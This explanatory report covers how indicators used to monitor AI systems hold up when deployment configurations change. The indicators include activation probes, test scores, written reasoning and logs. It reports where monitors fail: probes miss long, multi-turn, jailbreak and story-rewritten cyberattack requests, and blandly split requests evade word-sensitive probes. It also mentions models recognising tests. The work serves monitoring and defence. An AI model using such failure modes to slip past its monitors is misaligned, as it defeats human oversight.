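# Choosing indicators of an AI system's state that stay valid across deployment configurations

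## What is an indicator of an AI system's state, and what can change around it?

An indicator of an AI system's state is a measurable quantity that people use to judge something about the system that they cannot observe directly. For example, a company that runs a chatbot may want to know whether a user is seeking help with a cyberattack, or whether the model behind the chatbot recognises that it is being tested. Each of these facts is a target state, which the company has to infer from indicators such as numbers inside the model, test scores, the model's written reasoning, or records of what the system did.

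AI systems usually change after someone first checks an indicator on them. Developers release new model versions, customers rewrite the instructions, users paste in longer documents, and engineers connect new tools. Any of these changes can alter what a reading means, in a way that depends on which part of the system the indicator measures.

### From text to activations to output

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers. *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts* (Lee, 2024) compares these numbers to the longitude and latitude of a point on a map. The model passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which does arithmetic on them and passes new lists to the next. The model's weights, which are numbers learned in training, determine that arithmetic.

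Most current models use a design called the transformer, in which a mechanism called attention updates the list for each token using the lists for other tokens. The word "bank" therefore gets different numbers after "river" than after "savings". Deeper layers tend to hold more abstract features, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of general-purpose AI by an international group of experts. For example, when a model processes images, early layers detect edges and later layers detect faces.

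The intermediate lists of numbers are the model's activations. There is one list per token at every layer, so a conversation of 1,000 tokens in a model with 80 layers produces 80,000 lists. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. Activations carry much information about what the model is doing, but *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes them as hard to decode even with recent research tools.

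On its own, a model only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent, which can pursue a goal over many steps, by wrapping it in software called a scaffold. The scaffold sends the model a task and a list of available tools. When the model's output contains a request to use a tool, such as web search, the scaffold runs the search, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or the scaffold stops it. A test of an agent therefore tests the model and the scaffold together, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* includes this point in its definitions.

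### The deployment configuration

A model's deployment configuration is everything fixed around it while it is in use. The table lists each part and one possible change to it.

| Part | What it is | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights version | The numbers the model learned in training | The developer trains the model further on a large collection of radiological images |
| Numerical precision | How finely the computer stores each number | An operator stores the weights in 8 bits each instead of 16, to save memory |
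| Adapters | Small sets of extra weights added to the originals | A hospital adds an adapter trained on its own clinical notes |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that come before the user's first message | A retailer restricts a general assistant to questions about returns |
| Context length | The amount of text the model processes at once | A user pastes in a whole codebase where others ask one question |
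| Tools | Programs the model can call | An engineer connects a web browser |
| Permissions | What those tools may do | An agent that could only read customer records can now issue refunds |
| Scaffold | The software that runs the loop | A developer adds a memory that carries notes from one session to the next |

These changes affect an indicator in different ways. New weights, a new adapter or lower precision change the model's arithmetic, so the same sentence produces different activations. A new system prompt or a longer document changes only the input, but that can be enough to cause problems. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) identifies the move from short to long inputs as a shift that existing classifiers on activations handle badly. Widening permissions need not change anything inside the model, but a mistaken refund request that the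 software used to reject now costs money.

Different organisations are often responsible for different parts. For example, one company may build a customer-service chatbot on another company's system, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes. The supplier may keep updating that system after release. The people who checked an indicator may then have no control over the configuration in which others rely on it, and may not know when that configuration changes.

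### Direct and inferred readings

Engineers dealt with the gap between a target state and its indicator long before language models. One example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Early on 28 March 1979, a fault in the secondary cooling circuit shut down the reactor in Unit 2. Pressure in the main cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it, as intended. The valve should have closed about ten seconds later, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it as steam.

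The control room's instruments nevertheless indicated that the valve was closed, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. The World Nuclear Association's *Three Mile Island Accident* explains that the instruments showed only that a "close" signal had gone to the valve, and that the operators had no instrument for its actual position. A light on the panel came on when the valve's electrical control had power and went out when the power stopped. The operators took the dark light to mean that the valve was closed. The light accurately indicated the command, but it was a good guide to the valve's position only as long as the valve responded to the command.

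The operators also had no gauge for the water level around the reactor core, since the vessel was always full in normal operation. They relied instead on the level in the pressurizer, a connected tank that kept the system under pressure. Because the relief valve was stuck open, water surged into that tank and its level rose while the system was losing water. The operators concluded there was too much water and cut back the emergency supply. The core overheated, and later inspection showed that at least 45% of it had melted.

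A direct reading measures the target state itself, as a position sensor on the valve would have done. An inferred reading is a proxy: it measures something else that is associated with the target state, and that link can break. The pressurizer gauge is the closer parallel to an AI system whose configuration changes, because its link to the water around the core held throughout normal operation, then broke while the gauge was still measuring its own tank correctly.

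For AI systems, only some target states can be read directly. Someone can find out whether an agent deleted a file by checking the disk. There is no direct way to measure whether a user meant harm or whether a model recognised a test, so every available indicator of those states is a proxy.

### Four kinds of indicator

**Activations.** The usual way to read activations is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a target state. They collect example conversations, label each one as positive or negative, run them through the model and save the activations from one layer. The simplest probe then computes

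score = σ( b + (1/n) Σ w · x_j )

where x_j is the activation for token j, n is the number of tokens, and w is a list of coefficients, one for each number in the activation. The probe multiplies each number by its coefficient, adds up the results, and averages over all the tokens. It then adds a constant b, and the function σ squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until positive examples tend to score high and negative ones low.

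In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes of several designs on activations from layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, a model whose weights anyone can download. The target state was a "high-stakes" interaction, in which the model's output could lead to serious harm. GPT-4o wrote and labelled the training examples. In one positive example, someone worries that an exploit shown at a conference could disrupt a whole network. One negative example is a quarrel about where to have dinner. Probes need little extra compute because the model computes the activations anyway. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that they use about a million times less compute than monitoring with a medium-sized language model. Google already runs probes on live traffic to its Gemini models.

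Reading activations requires access to the running model. The developer has this access, as does anyone who runs an open-weight model (one whose weights can be downloaded) on their own machines. Customers who use a closed model through an API, an interface that takes in text and returns text, usually do not.

The **test behaviour** indicator is a score on a set of tasks. Each attempt at a task is a trial, and a program, another model or a person may grade the result. Even in a fixed configuration, results vary between runs. An agent that succeeds in 75% of trials will pass three in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). A score can also fail to reflect what it is meant to measure. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better result than the expected answer.

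Behavioural tests are the most widely available kind of indicator because anyone who can send inputs to a system can run them. Before release, that means only the developer and the testers it invites. Outside testers measure whatever configuration the company serves them, often without seeing its system prompt.

**Written reasoning.** Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle whose answer is a coffee bean. A model without this step answered "sugar cube" and gave a long justification. The reasoning model wrote out how a pencil, coffee beans and a candle fit the clues before it chose the coffee bean. A human or automated monitor can read such text for signs of the target state, such as a remark that the task looks like a test. However, the model generates this text,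 and it is not guaranteed to include everything that affected the answer. The developer of a closed model has the full text and decides whether outsiders get all of it, a summary or nothing. Anyone who runs an open-weight reasoning model can read the full text.

**Actions and logs.** An agent leaves records of its tool calls, the files it changed and the messages it sent. Anthropic separates the transcript, the complete record of a run, from the outcome, the state of the outside world at the end. A booking agent may end by claiming that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. The database entry is the booking itself, so this kind of indicator can come closest to a direct reading, though it gives less evidence of why the agent acted. The logs belong to whoever operates the scaffold and the tools, which is often the customer rather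 than the model's developer. When AI companies use agents internally, outsiders may see no logs at all.

### From scores to alarms

Most of these indicators produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which that score triggers a response. Suppose a probe scores ten conversations, five harmful and five harmless, and the operator sets it to raise an alarm above 0.65.

| Conversation | Score | Truth | Alarm at 0.65? |
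|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | Harmful | Yes |
| B | 0.85 | Harmful | Yes |
| C | 0.75 | Harmless | Yes |
| D | 0.70 | Harmful | Yes |
| E | 0.60 | Harmful | No |
| F | 0.50 | Harmless | No |
| G | 0.40 | Harmless | No |
| H | 0.30 | Harmful | No |
| I | 0.20 | Harmless | No |
| J | 0.10 | Harmless | No |

Recall is the share of harmful conversations that raise an alarm. The probe catches A, B and D out of five, so recall is 3/5, or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that raise an alarm. Only C does, so the rate is 1/5, or 20%. Raising the threshold can reduce false alarms, but it can also lower recall. At 0.80, the false alarm disappears and recall falls to 2/5. At 0.25, the probe catches all five harmful conversations but also flags three of the five harmless ones.

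AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores rank the conversations, regardless of the threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful conversation scores above a random harmless one. Five harmful and five harmless conversations make 25 pairs. A and B each outscore all five harmless conversations, D and E each outscore four, and H outscores two, so 5 + 5 + 4 + 4 + 2 = 20 pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 20/25, or 0.80. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.0.

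An indicator can have a high AUROC and still miss many cases when its false positive rate is kept low. The probe design that McKenzie and colleagues chose had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development data. On their test data, at a false positive rate of 1%, their best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes conversations, and the best language model they compared it with detected 55%.

Even a 1% false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms when harmful conversations are rare. Half the conversations in those datasets were high-stakes, and half of those in the toy set are harmful, but a busy service might handle only 1,000 harmful conversations in a million. A probe with 43% recall and a 1% false positive rate would then raise 430 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so about one alarm in 24 would be correct. McKenzie and colleagues therefore advise against using such a probe alone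 where a false alarm directly affects a user. They propose using it as a first filter that passes doubtful cases to a check that uses more compute.

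## What does it mean for an indicator to stay valid?

An operator who sets a threshold in one deployment configuration usually wants to keep using it in the next. Whether that works depends on how the operator uses the probe's scores. The requirements on the probe are lowest for a team that reads the 100 highest-scoring conversations each day, higher for a service that blocks users automatically, and highest for a developer who compares scores between two model versions.

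### Three demands

Let S be an indicator's score, Z the target state and C the configuration. For a yes-or-no state, Z is 1 for a real case and 0 for a harmless one.

The weakest demand is stable ranking. In every configuration c, real cases must tend to score above harmless ones:

P( S of a real case > S of a harmless case | C = c ) stays close to 1

This is the AUROC, computed separately in each configuration. The team that reads from the top of a list needs nothing more.

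Stable error rates are harder to achieve. A threshold t must give the same false positive rate and the same recall everywhere:

P( S > t | Z = z, C = c ) = P( S > t | Z = z ), for z = 0 and z = 1

The blocking service needs this, because nobody looks at a conversation before the threshold takes effect.

Stable meaning requires the whole distribution of scores to be the same in every configuration once the target state is fixed:

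P( S | Z = z, C = c ) = P( S | Z = z ), for every z and c

A developer who reports that a new model recognises tests more often than the old one assumes that the indicator's scores mean the same thing for both models. Otherwise, the scores could differ even when the state does not. For a yes-or-no state, stable meaning implies equal error rates at every threshold, and therefore equal AUROC, but equal AUROC does not imply stable meaning.

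### A shift in every score

Suppose a probe's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with mean 0 on harmless conversations and mean 3 on real cases. The operator sets the threshold at 2.33, so the probe flags 1% of harmless conversations and about 75% of real cases. The difference between a random real score and a random harmless one has mean 3 and standard deviation √2, so the AUROC is Φ(3/√2) ≈ 0.98, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

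A new system prompt then raises every score by 1. Both groups shift equally, so the AUROC stays at 0.98. But the alarm threshold is now only 1.33 standard deviations above the mean score for harmless conversations, so about 9% of them raise an alarm. Recall rises to 95%, so someone who tests the probe only on known real cases would conclude that it had improved.

If one conversation in 1,000 is a real case, a million conversations in the old configuration produce about 750 correct alarms and 9,900 false ones, so 7% of alarms are correct. In the new configuration, they produce about 950 correct alarms and 92,000 false ones, so only 1% are correct. If conversations from both configurations are merged into one ranked list, a harmless conversation from the new configuration also outranks a real case from the old one in about 8% of pairs, compared with 2% when both conversations come from the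 same configuration.

Recalibrating on harmless traffic fixes this case. The operator collects harmless conversations in the new configuration and sets the threshold at the score that 1% of them exceed, which is 3.33. The false positive rate then returns to 1%, recall to 75% and the share of alarms that are real to 7%. The operator barely needs labels, because real cases are so rare that the 99th percentile of all traffic, 3.36, is close to 3.33. Sample size matters more than labels. With a sample of 1,000 conversations, only about ten lie above the threshold, and the false positive rate will typically miss its target by about 0.3 percentage points.

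### Why guarantees lapse

Conformal prediction methods turn this kind of calibration into a guarantee. For example, a developer could score 999 harmless conversations and set the threshold at the 990th lowest score. If the next harmless conversation comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, and only ten of those places are above the threshold. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 1%, however the scores are distributed.

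The argument depends on exchangeability, which means that the old and new scores could swap places without changing the probabilities. A configuration change can break this. After the shift in the example, many more new scores rank near the top and the promised 1% becomes about 9%, even though the calibration data are unchanged. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) makes the same point about robot monitors and adds that dependence between successive readings can also void the guarantee. Fresh harmless data from the new configuration can restore the guarantee for false alarms, but cannot guarantee anything about recall.

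Mahato and Ren's experiment shows that a probe can rank steps well and still not provide a usable alarm. They trained a probe on the activations of OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements, to recognise the steps shortly before a failure. With a black rectangle covering part of the image, the probe had an AUROC of 0.972 on steps from failed episodes. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from episodes with unaltered images, but the probe still raised an average of 3.32 warnings per unaltered episode. Warnings were active in under 3% of steps, but each episode has many steps. Some of the warnings may have been justified, since the robot succeeded in only 57 of 100 unaltered episodes.

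When the researchers shifted the camera image instead of covering it, the same probe had an AUROC of 0.689, so it also lost much of its ranking ability. The 0.972 is probably an overestimate, because training and test episodes shared tasks and starting positions.

### Measurement invariance

Psychologists have long faced a version of this problem when they give one questionnaire to different groups of people. Their term for stable meaning is measurement invariance. Adolf, Schuurman and colleagues (2014), in *Measurement invariance within and between individuals*, give a general definition that they take from the psychometrician Gideon Mellenbergh:

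f( Y | Z = z ) = f( Y | Z = z, X = x ), for all z and x

Here Y is the set of indicators, Z is the unobserved trait or state, and X is anything that might bias the indicators. In their example, two equally agreeable people should get the same score on each question, apart from random error, even if one is more eager to make a good impression. If X is the deployment configuration, this condition is the third demand above.

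It is not obvious that a configuration should count as a "group" in this sense. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) requires invariance for comparisons between humans and models, or between different model architectures, but treats comparisons across prompt variants and model versions as a matter of reliability and stability. Adolf and colleagues read Mellenbergh's definition more broadly, applying it to variables that change within one person, such as mood or time. Their reading suits deployment better because a new system prompt may change how often a model recognises a test, how the probe scores that recognition, or both. Repeating the measurement cannot separate these two effects; that requires comparing probe scores across configurations at a fixed level of the target state.

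To test invariance, researchers usually assume a linear model. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, who argue against giving AI models tests designed for humans, write it as

X_i = α_i + λ_i · ξ + ε_i

where X_i is the score on item i, ξ is the latent state and ε_i is noise. The intercept α_i is the expected score when the state is zero. The loading λ_i is how much the score moves when the state rises by one unit. In the worked example the loading is 3 throughout, and the new system prompt changes the intercept from 0 to 1.

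Researchers then check a series of increasingly strict conditions. *Scale length does matter* (D'Urso, De Roover and colleagues, 2021) sets out these conditions for questionnaires. The table applies them to configurations, with c marking the configuration.

| Level | What must be the same in every configuration | What it allows an operator to do |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which indicators measure which states | Treat the readings as being about the same state |
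| Metric | Also the loadings: λ_ic = λ_i | Compare differences between scores, but not their absolute levels |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts: α_ic = α_i | Compare average scores |
| Strict | Also the amount of noise | Keep the threshold and expect the same error rates |

These levels do not match the three demands exactly. Ranking can remain stable with unequal loadings, as long as the loading stays positive and large compared with the noise. Stable error rates require more than the scalar level. If the standard deviation of the noise in the example grew from 1 to 1.5 and nothing else changed, average scores would stay the same but the false positive rate would rise from 1% to 6%.

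The linear model also shows why recalibration worked. From harmless traffic, the operator can estimate the new intercept and the noise around it, but not the loading, because the target state is never present in that traffic. An operator who recalibrates on harmless traffic is therefore assuming that the gap between real and harmless cases is the same as before.

### When the meaning changes

Suppose the probe was responding partly to words such as "exploit" and "payload", which were common in the real cases used to build it. A new scaffold splits each request into small, blandly worded steps, so those words no longer appear. Harmless conversations score the same as before, but the mean score for real cases drops from 3 to 1.

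| Case | AUROC | False positive rate | Recall | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original configuration | 0.98 | 1% | 75% | 7% |
| Every score rises by 1, old threshold | 0.98 | 9% | 95% | 1% |
| Every score rises by 1, recalibrated | 0.98 | 1% | 75% | 7% |
| Real cases fall to mean 1, recalibrated | 0.76 | 1% | 9% | 1% |

Recalibration changes nothing here, because the 99th percentile of harmless traffic is still 2.33, which keeps the false positive rate on target. The probe now misses 91% of real cases, but the total number of alarms falls only from about 10,600 to 10,000 per million conversations, which an operator could easily mistake for ordinary variation. To discover the problem, the operator needs real cases from the new configuration. These occur in one in 1,000 conversations, so finding 100 of them means reading about 100,000 conversations chosen at random.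 Operators can write artificial cases instead, but those may differ from what real users do. Other changes can weaken a loading in the same way, such as fine-tuning the model without retraining the probe.

*Consequences of Disregarding Metric Invariance on Diagnosis and Prognosis Using Psychological Tests* (Blanco-Canitrot, Alvarado and Ondé, 2018) uses a simulation to show how pooled results can hide such a loss. The researchers simulated two groups of 100 people taking a ten-item test, which was used to identify those who were high on a separate criterion. At first the test found about 75% of them in each group, a measure called sensitivity or recall. The researchers then replaced one group's items, one at a time, with items with a loading of zero. By the end, sensitivity had fallen to 38% in that group. It had risen to 83% in the other group, whose items had not changed, because the cut-off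 for the combined sample had moved. The pooled sensitivity was 61%, which described neither group. Average scores would not have revealed the problem, because changing the loadings this way leaves group means unchanged.

Personality tests on language models provide a real example. Many questionnaires pair statements with opposite meanings, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", and reverse the scoring of one. Sühr and colleagues point out that a model that always gives the same answer therefore gets a middling score. If it answers 4 to both statements on a five-point scale, one answer is reversed to 2 and the average is 3. Human averages in one reference sample ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model's score looks human even though it contains no information about personality.

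*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites results from Meyer and colleagues that suggest this is common. They gave 29 questionnaires to 56 models. In humans, average answers to the two kinds of statement had correlations between −0.69 and −0.82, as expected if people who agree with one kind disagree with the other. In the models, the correlations were between +0.61 and +0.81. General response habits accounted for 81–90% of the variance in the models' answers, compared with 9–16% in humans. If a questionnaire meant to measure extraversion instead measures a model's tendency to agree with any statement, adjusting the threshold cannot fix it.

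Strict invariance is rare even in measurements of humans. *Measurement Invariance* (Van De Schoot, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) describes a study of soldiers before and after deployment to Afghanistan or Iraq, in which the thresholds between answers had moved so much that comparing trauma symptoms over time was virtually impossible. The researchers recommended treating the scores before and after as measures of separate things. Some statisticians instead test for approximate invariance, which allows small differences in intercepts and loadings. This seems a more realistic standard for AI systems too, provided someone works out how large a difference the alarm can tolerate. In the example above, a shift of 0.1 would raise the false positive rate only from 1% to 1.3%.

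If the target state is a matter of degree, an indicator's error rates can also change across configurations even when its meaning stays the same. *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance* (Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts, 2008) showed that a test can work identically in two groups and still have different sensitivity and specificity in each, because the groups differ in how much of the trait they have. *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited* (Heesen and Romeijn, 2022) later corrected and generalised the results. For example, a probe might give equally dangerous requests the same scores everywhere, but its recall will still be lower in a service that receives mostly borderline cases than in one that receives mostly extreme ones.

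### Invariant prediction and base rates

Causal statistics approaches stability from the other direction. Measurement invariance fixes the state and asks whether the score behaves the same. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, fix the predictors and ask whether the target behaves the same. For a set S* of predictors and every environment e, they require

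Y^e = g( X^e_S*, ε^e )

where the function g is the same everywhere, and the noise ε^e has the same distribution everywhere and is independent of the predictors. Equivalently, the distribution of the target Y, given those predictors, does not depend on the environment. The predictors themselves may vary freely.

Peters and colleagues show that the direct causes of Y have this property as long as nothing intervenes on Y itself. Indirect causes, or an incomplete set of direct ones, may not have it. Suppose Y is whether an agent deletes a file. A working delete command and the permission to run it produce a deletion regardless of which system prompt led to the command. An anxious remark in the model's written reasoning might precede deletions in one configuration and be unrelated to them in another.

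One way to search for causes is to collect data from several environments, find every set of predictors whose relationship to the target stays the same across them, and keep the predictors that all those sets share. This method can rule out few sets if the environments are alike. With a single environment and normally distributed data, every set of predictors can pass. The same limitation applies to indicators, since a probe that works well in one configuration has not been tested for stability across others.

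Most indicators of a hidden state are effects of that state rather than causes. This makes P(state | score) fragile even if P(score | state) is perfectly stable, as Bayes' rule shows:

share of alarms that are real = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The base rate is the share of all cases that are real. When one case in 1,000 is real, 7% of the original probe's alarms are real. On a test set where half the cases are real, 99% of its alarms would be.

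In research on algorithmic fairness, *The impossibility of "fairness"* (2017) shows that if two groups have different base rates, a predictor with equal error rates in both cannot also have an equal share of correct alarms, unless it is infallible or trivial. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) extends this conflict to learned representations. If the representations have the same distribution within each class in every group, predictions based on them cannot also be calibrated in every group when base rates differ. The same limits apply when the groups are deployments, so an operator who moves a probe from a general chatbot to a security tool has to estimate the new base rate, even if the probe detects the state equally well in both.

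### Detecting change is not detecting failure

Since labelled failures are scarce, operators may prefer to watch for any unusual change and investigate it. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, tested this idea on programs that AI agents had written to carry out tasks without calling a model at each step. In their largest test, 40 programs played the arcade game Seaquest. The researchers altered the game in 25 ways, giving 1,000 combinations of program and change, and ran each for ten episodes. They counted a combination as failing if the program kept less than half of its original score. By that standard, 295 failed and 705 still worked.

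A general drift monitor learned from 20 normal episodes of each program. It recorded the usual ranges of statistics such as how often each kind of object moved, appeared or vanished, plus a minimum number of rescues. It raised an alarm when a run fell outside these limits. It flagged only 3% of unchanged episodes. Among the changed combinations, it flagged 97% of those that failed but also 73% of those that still worked, and only 36% of those it flagged were failures.

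That figure also depends on the base rate. Almost 30% of the combinations in the experiment failed. If only 5% of changes were harmful, about 6% or 7% of flagged changes would be failures at the same detection rates.

A simpler rule, which raised an alarm when rescues in an episode fell below half the program's normal average, did better. On the programs for which Cao and colleagues report it, it missed 7% of failures and flagged 11% of working combinations. Of the changed combinations it flagged, 82% were failures. The rule measures the outcome that defines success, whereas most of the general monitor's statistics describe the surroundings.

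The programs' own checks had the opposite weakness, missing 52% of failures in Seaquest. One program checked that reaching a diver increased the number of divers on board by one. When a change made the divers swim away, the submarine never reached one, so the check never ran and raised no alarm, even though rescues fell to zero.

Even so, a drift monitor can be useful if investigations take little effort. Cao and colleagues replayed ten-day deployments of failing Seaquest programs. Without repair, the programs retained 35% of normal task success. When the agent was brought back to repair the program after alarms from the general monitor, they retained 81%. In this role, an alarm prompts a re-check of the system to determine whether anything is wrong.

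The monitor was much less useful in AppWorld, where programs compile daily reports from simulated apps. There it flagged 36% of failing combinations and 37% of working ones, so an alarm did not indicate whether a program had failed. Many changes affected formats and identities that the monitor did not record. The simple outcome rule could not be used either, because a program in AppWorld cannot observe whether its report is correct.

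## Do probes survive longer, multi-turn and unfamiliar inputs?

A probe can fail even when the model stays the same, because its coefficients and threshold come from examples that may be shorter or simpler than the text it now scores, or about other subjects. Probes have generalized fairly well to new subjects and writing styles, at least in how they rank inputs, but much less well to long inputs.

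### From synthetic messages to real conversations

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes for high-stakes conversations only on synthetic messages. GPT-4o generated pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, then wrote messages that someone in each situation might send. The training set had about 8,000 messages of roughly 20 to 200 words, in four languages and tones from casual to angry. The researchers removed ambiguous messages and those that a simple word-counting classifier could sort by giveaway words such as "minor" or "trivial".

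The researchers then tested the probes on six outside datasets, including chatbot conversations, clinical notes, doctor–patient dialogues and requests to use tools. They did not use two of the six when choosing the probe's design. The chosen probe had a mean AUROC of 0.916. The monitored model itself, Llama-3.3-70B, did better when prompted to judge the same conversations, with 0.929 in one comparison and 0.970 in another, but the probe needs much less compute.

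The probe did worse on some inputs than its average suggests. On posts about mental health, it did worse than almost every language model in the comparison, and the researchers do not know why. GPT-4o also labelled the test data, so the probe may have succeeded partly by reproducing GPT-4o's idea of high stakes, although human annotators largely agreed with the labels. Adding just 32 labelled examples from the new setting improved the probe, and with more examples it overtook the prompted Llama-3.3-70B.

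One probe ranked unfamiliar inputs well but still missed many high-stakes cases. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) retested activation probes on data from this project, using thresholds set on 69 separate harmless cases. The probe had an AUROC of 0.945. With a limit of 5% on false alarms, it flagged 1% of harmless test cases and caught 50% of high-stakes ones. With a limit of 10%, it flagged 2% and caught 65%. The thresholds were cautious because Gao required 95% confidence that the limit would hold. With only 69 cases, this requirement put the 5% threshold at the highest score among them.

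McKenzie and colleagues also wrote roughly 100 difficult prompts by hand. The probe flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", and stopped flagging it when they deleted "emergency". Its score for a harmful request could fall when they placed the request after a harmless one, such as a request for a three-day plan for Barcelona. That weakness matters more as the harmless part grows, but none of their inputs was longer than 4,000 tokens.

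### Testing probes on Gemini

Kramár and colleagues tested inputs more than 200 times as long. Their probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to detect because they resemble ordinary defensive security work and, to a lesser extent, ordinary programming.

The researchers trained the probes on short ordinary requests, on attacks, and on harmless security questions that look like attacks. The attacks and security questions included both single prompts and multi-turn conversations. In the multi-turn attacks, the user starts innocently and becomes openly malicious over several turns. The researchers chose thresholds using only short ordinary requests and short attacks. They counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, since real attacks are very rare.

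The test data differed from the training data even within the same category. For example, the ordinary requests in training came from one Google product, while those in the test came from another and were all about programming. The training data contained no long inputs. The researchers made the long test inputs by adding whole code repositories to a short request until the prompt was close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the long attacks, the harmful request came at the start, at the end, or just before the last repository.

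### Averages and maxima

The simplest probe they tested is the mean probe, which averages the scores of all the tokens. Suppose a harmful request takes up 20 tokens, each scoring +5, and every other token scores −0.5. In a text of 100 tokens, the mean is (20 × 5 − 80 × 0.5)/100 = +0.6. In a text of 10,000 tokens, it is (20 × 5 − 9,980 × 0.5)/10,000 ≈ −0.49. With a threshold at zero, the probe misses the request in any text longer than 220 tokens, even though the harmful tokens still score +5.

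An attention probe replaces the plain average with a weighted one. It first passes each activation through a small neural network, which gives a new list y_j for each token j, and then computes

attention score = Σ_h [ Σ_j exp(q_h · y_j) (v_h · y_j) / Σ_j exp(q_h · y_j) ]

Here v_h · y_j is the token's score and exp(q_h · y_j) is its weight. Each of several "heads", indexed by h, has its own learned lists q_h and v_h. If a single head gives each harmful token 20 times the weight of any other token, the score in the example is +4.1 at 100 tokens. But the combined weight of the other tokens still grows with the length of the text, so the score falls to −0.29 by 10,000 tokens. With attention, the probe fails at about 4,000 tokens instead of 220.

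The MultiMax probe, which Kramár and colleagues introduced, drops the average and takes the highest-scoring token for each head:

MultiMax score = Σ_h max_j ( v_h · y_j )

With one head, the example scores +5 at any length. However, every extra harmless token is another chance for a false alarm. If each token independently has a probability p of exceeding the threshold by accident, the risk for a text of n tokens is

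P(false alarm) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 1 in 100,000, the risk is 0.1% for 100 tokens, 9.5% for 10,000, and more than 99.9% for a million. Gao applies the same formula to agents that attempt a task repeatedly, so a 5% false-alarm rate per attempt becomes 40% over ten independent attempts. Neighbouring tokens share a context, so their errors tend to occur together rather than independently. The risk therefore usually grows more slowly than the formula predicts, and would not grow at all if all the tokens always crossed the threshold together.

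A rolling-window probe is a compromise. It computes an attention-weighted average within every stretch of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest result. For one head, with a_j for the token's weight and s_j for its score,

rolling score = max_t [ Σ a_j s_j / Σ a_j ], summing over tokens t − 9 to t

The 20 harmful tokens fill at least one whole window, so the score stays at +5. If a single harmless token scores +5 by accident and the other nine tokens in its window score −0.5, the window averages only +0.05 with equal weights. That is too low to cross a threshold of 1, for example.

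The best probe design for one target state and input length can be a poor choice for another. Short windows work when the evidence is in a few adjacent tokens, but the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of it. McKenzie and colleagues found that, on their shorter texts, attention and plain averages beat both the maximum and rolling windows of 40 tokens.

### Error rates by type of shift

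The table gives Kramár and colleagues' results for four probe designs, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as a prompted classifier for comparison. The second column shows whether the probes' training data included each category.

| Test data | In probe training? | Mean | Attention | MultiMax | Rolling window | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False positive rate** | | | | | | |
| Short ordinary requests | Yes | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
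| Short harmless security questions | Yes | 11.4% | 10.1% | 4.7% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Multi-turn harmless security talk | Yes | 8.2% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Long ordinary requests | No | 0.5% | 0.0% | 7.8% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| **Share of attacks missed** | | | | | | |
| Short attacks | Yes | 13.7% | 10.0% | 15.3% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Multi-turn attacks | Yes | 63.3% | 35.9% | 30.5% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
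| Long attacks | No | 99.1% | 87.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Known jailbreaks | No | 70.5% | 2.4% | 5.2% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | No | 47.6% | 43.4% | 44.8% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The long inputs produced both failures that the arithmetic predicts. The mean probe missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones, while its false positive rate on ordinary requests fell from 1.1% to 0.5%. An operator who watched only false alarms would have thought the probe was working better. The probe's overall figure, a weighted test error of 6.2%, would also have hidden the fact that it missed nearly every long attack.

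MultiMax, by contrast, caught almost every long attack, but its false positive rate on ordinary requests rose from 0.3% to 7.8% at the same threshold. If errors were independent, a rate of 0.3% at 1,000 tokens would have risen much further, to about 93% at 900,000. A version of MultiMax with 20 heads flagged 82% of long ordinary requests. A probe that was trained with attention and used the maximum only at inference missed no long attacks but flagged 44% of long ordinary requests.

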